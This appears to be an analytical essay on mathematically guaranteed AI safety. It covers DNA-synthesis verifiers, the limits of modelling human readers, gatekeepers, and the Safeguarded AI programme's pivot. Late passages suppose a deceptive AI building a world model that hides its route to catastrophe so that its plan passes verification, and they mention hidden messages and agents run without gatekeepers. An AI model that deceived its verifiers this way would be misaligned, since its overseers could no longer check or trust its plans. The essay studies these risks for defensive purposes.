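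Defenders reply that a verifier doesn't have to predict the course of a disease. A virus must enter a cell to infect it, so the machine could refuse any sequence that codes for a protein that might help a virus into a human cell. If a virus has 30 proteins and human cells have about 3,000 kinds of protein on their surfaces, the verifier has 90,000 pairs to check, which is far less work than simulating a body. The rule is stricter than necessary, and defenders accept that it would block some useful gene therapies.

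It is less clear that the rule is sound. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a check that considered only the proteins could miss them. Some poisons cause harm without any virus. And a program that predicts which molecules interact will sometimes be wrong, so the verifier would need a limit on the program's errors. The engineer can extend the rule whenever somebody finds a gap, but the proof can't show that no gaps remain.

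The narrow guarantee is that the machine never makes the listed pathogens. A stricter version is that it makes only sequences that a safety board has approved and cryptographically signed.

| Guarantee | What the world model must contain | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The machine makes nothing that could harm health | how any sequence could cause disease | the model omits a way of causing harm |
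| The machine makes nothing on a list | the order, the list and the machine | someone orders a harmful sequence that isn't listed |
| The machine makes only what a board has approved | the order, the signature and the machine | the board approves something harmful, and useful research waits for permission |

Neither narrow guarantee requires any biology in the proof. Biologists still have to write the list or judge the applications, so the problem has moved, as Hatfield-Dodds would say. But they already make such decisions, and they can consider one sequence at a time.

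The proof also has to describe the machine actually in the laboratory. Critics ask how a buyer could know that her machine contains the circuits in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing faults. Defenders propose cryptographic labels that tie a proof to a machine, and sensors that erase the machine's secret keys if someone tampers with it. In the programme's 2026 plan, Ammann still treats this as an open problem, because someone who did not produce a proof needs a good reason to believe that it applies to the system they have. A guarantee for one machine also doesn't restrict an attacker who can use another machine without the same controls.

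### A system that talks to people

Conversation is harder to bound because the world model has to include the people who read the system's output. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be highly accurate and also understandable, and they note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They therefore recommend listing people's possible reactions without assigning probabilities to them. Whether this works depends on how much the list has to include.

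If a world model includes everything a person is physically able to do, then some reader might attack someone after any message from a chatbot, even "good morning". The worst-case probability of harm is then one for every message, so the guarantee is vacuous. Comparing each message with silence doesn't help, because the model also allows a reader who would have stayed peaceful if the chatbot had said nothing but who turns violent after "good morning". The worst-case *increase* in the probability of harm is therefore also one.

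The list can be much shorter when harm depends on people's bodies instead of their minds. Suppose a robot arm takes half a second to stop, and nobody near it moves faster than 2 metres per second. If the arm begins to stop whenever someone comes within 1 metre of the area it can reach, it will be still by the time the person gets there. This model allows people to move in any direction for any reason, and the engineer can measure how fast they move.

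The behaviour of a large group can be easier to bound than that of one person. Suppose each of a million households has a 1 per cent chance of switching on a kettle in a given minute, independently of the others. The expected number is 10,000, and the chance of more than 10,600 is about one in a billion. A grid operator can therefore plan for the demand without predicting what any single household will do. The calculation fails if the households stop acting independently, as when a popular television programme ends and many people switch on their kettles at once. A chatbot with millions of users could also make their behaviour correlated, because a change to the model can alter its answers to all of them on the same day.

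Neither approach covers open conversation. For that, the engineer would have to put an upper bound on how strongly any text could influence any reader. She could measure the effects of 10,000 messages, but the result would apply only to similar messages, and a system that searches for persuasive text may find others with stronger effects. Forbidding false statements wouldn't be enough, because true statements and genuine photographs can mislead people when presented out of context. No known law of psychology gives such a bound. So for now, if a model is certain to cover every reader, it is too broad for the engineer to prove anything useful about what a chatbot may say.

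Some of the approach's defenders accept this. They don't recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and prefer subjects that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. To narrow an AI's answers, they also suggest asking only questions with a single correct answer and requiring a proof that the answer is correct and unique. If someone asks for the prime factors of 8,051 in increasing order, the AI can only reply "83 and 97" or decline, which leaves it one bit of choice and no room for a hidden message. Few of the questions that people ask chatbots have a single answer that can be proved correct.

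Critics complain that supporters cite closed, well-understood systems to show that the method is feasible, but general-purpose AI to show that it is needed. This is a real gap in the case, because supporters demand a bound for any AI system that could cause a catastrophe, while their claim that people can build good enough models is convincing mainly for systems with simple surroundings. The case succeeds only for systems that are both dangerous and simple enough to model.

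Supporters can enlarge that group by guarding equipment instead of conversations, as with the hospital's dispensing machine. If DNA machines, power stations and computer networks reject dangerous commands, it matters less what a chatbot persuades people to try. But the owners of all this equipment would have to install the safeguards, and a sufficiently capable AI might build its own equipment without them.

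### Does a dangerous AI imply a predictable world?

Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. In many scenarios that worry people most, an AI makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably. It could hardly do this without predicting the results of its actions. They conclude that if AI systems can become powerful enough to seriously endanger humanity, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models.

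This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that chaos makes all long-range prediction impossible, because chaos would upset the AI's plans too. But a verifier needs much more information than a planner, because it must account for every route to catastrophe, while a planner needs only one. A planner can also avoid the parts of the world it can't model by choosing actions with predictable results, as a chess player does by forcing the opponent's replies.

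The planner can also tolerate more error than the verifier. If a plan has ten steps and the AI predicts each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan works about 60 per cent of the time. That success rate is high enough to be dangerous, especially if the AI can try again after a failure. But a verifier who understood the world equally well could not justify a limit of one in a million on the chance of harm.

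A planner also doesn't have to predict everything in advance. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, because it responds to the temperature as it changes. Verifiers can also respond to changes as they happen, to some extent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. With a shorter period, the model doesn't have to predict as far ahead, provided that the system can't start something during the period that causes harm after it.

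Some catastrophes do not require a reliable plan. An AI may damage a power grid by mistake because its model of the grid is poor. Dalrymple and colleagues make their argument about many of the most worrying scenarios, not all of them, so it does not cover such accidents.

Even if an AI has a good enough model of the world, people may not be able to use it. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well, and suggest that a readable model of the world may likewise be easier to obtain than a readable account of how an AI makes decisions. This is plausible for games and machines, whose rules people wrote. But an AI may know much about the world the way people know their native language, which they can speak without being able to write down its grammar. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that it might take an AI of human-level intelligence to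 turn all of its unspoken knowledge into code, and that by then it could be too late.

People would also have to trust the model. A simple program can check a hostile AI's proofs, but no program can check that the AI's world model matches reality. People can compare the model's predictions with what they observe, but a deceptive AI could build a model that is accurate about everything they are likely to observe and omits the route to catastrophe the AI intends to use. The dangerous plan would then pass verification even if every proof based on the model were valid.

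### Competition and the gatekeeper

Even if people can build the models, developers still have to use them. Hatfield-Dodds notes that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for present tools to verify. Defenders reply that they would verify what the AI produces, not the AI itself, which is the purpose of a gatekeeper.

He also doubts that verified software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, developers who accept the restriction will lose customers to those who don't. He also doesn't expect AI systems that only answer questions to stay that way. Someone can turn such a system into an agent by writing a simple loop that asks it which action to take next, carries out the action, and repeats. A gatekeeper could still block the agent's dangerous actions, but whoever writes the loop can leave the gatekeeper out,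 so the plan needs wide agreement as well as good mathematics.

### What happened to the largest programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme, which Ammann now directs, set out in 2024 under Dalrymple to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The hope was that successful demonstrations would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

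The first major change came in November 2025, when ARIA stopped its competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme's tools. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon appear in ordinary models. He had also come to expect that the programme would probably select none of the applicants.

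In 2026 Ammann's programme also dropped a planned call for projects that would have used AI to control physical systems, and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than a general-purpose chatbot, but the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available had proved false as AI progressed. This considerably weakens the case for gatekeepers, because a gatekeeper around one copy of a model has no effect on copies that run without one.

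Ammann's May 2026 thesis adds a political reason. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient.

None of these decisions followed from a failed attempt to model a complex system. The programme changed course before the main demonstrations on physical systems, so it has not shown whether the original method would have worked there. Some early projects continued, including one in which a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The programme has not announced a guarantee for a working supply chain.

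The reasons ARIA gave partly support and partly weaken the claim that people can build what they need in time. AI became able to help with formal work sooner than the programme's designers expected, which makes proofs easier to obtain, but the same progress left less time to persuade governments and developers to require them.

The programme runs until the end of 2027 and still aims to provide quantitative guarantees. It is building open-source tools that many AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs, while a small team of people checks the assumptions. Ammann wants the modelling language to describe software, physical motion, chance and unknown odds together. She hopes to move on from cybersecurity to energy, transport and medical devices. She is more cautious about climate, epidemics and whole economies, where she says verifiers may have to check whether a model is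 consistent instead of whether it is correct. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so showing consistency would be a much weaker result than a bound on harm.

The new focus suits the method, because engineers can describe software and networks far more exactly than people or diseases. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose parts increasingly connect over the public internet. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes something similar for the buildings in which AI models run. Its design combines strict partitions, one-way data links and formal methods, and RAND thinks such centres could be built today. They would protect AI models from attackers backed by foreign states, but would not stop a model from giving its owner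 dangerous advice.

People may still have to trust AI even when they use formal tools. Ammann expects AI agents to do much of the formal work without anyone trusting them blindly, but says that how much they can contribute still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Her open questions include whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
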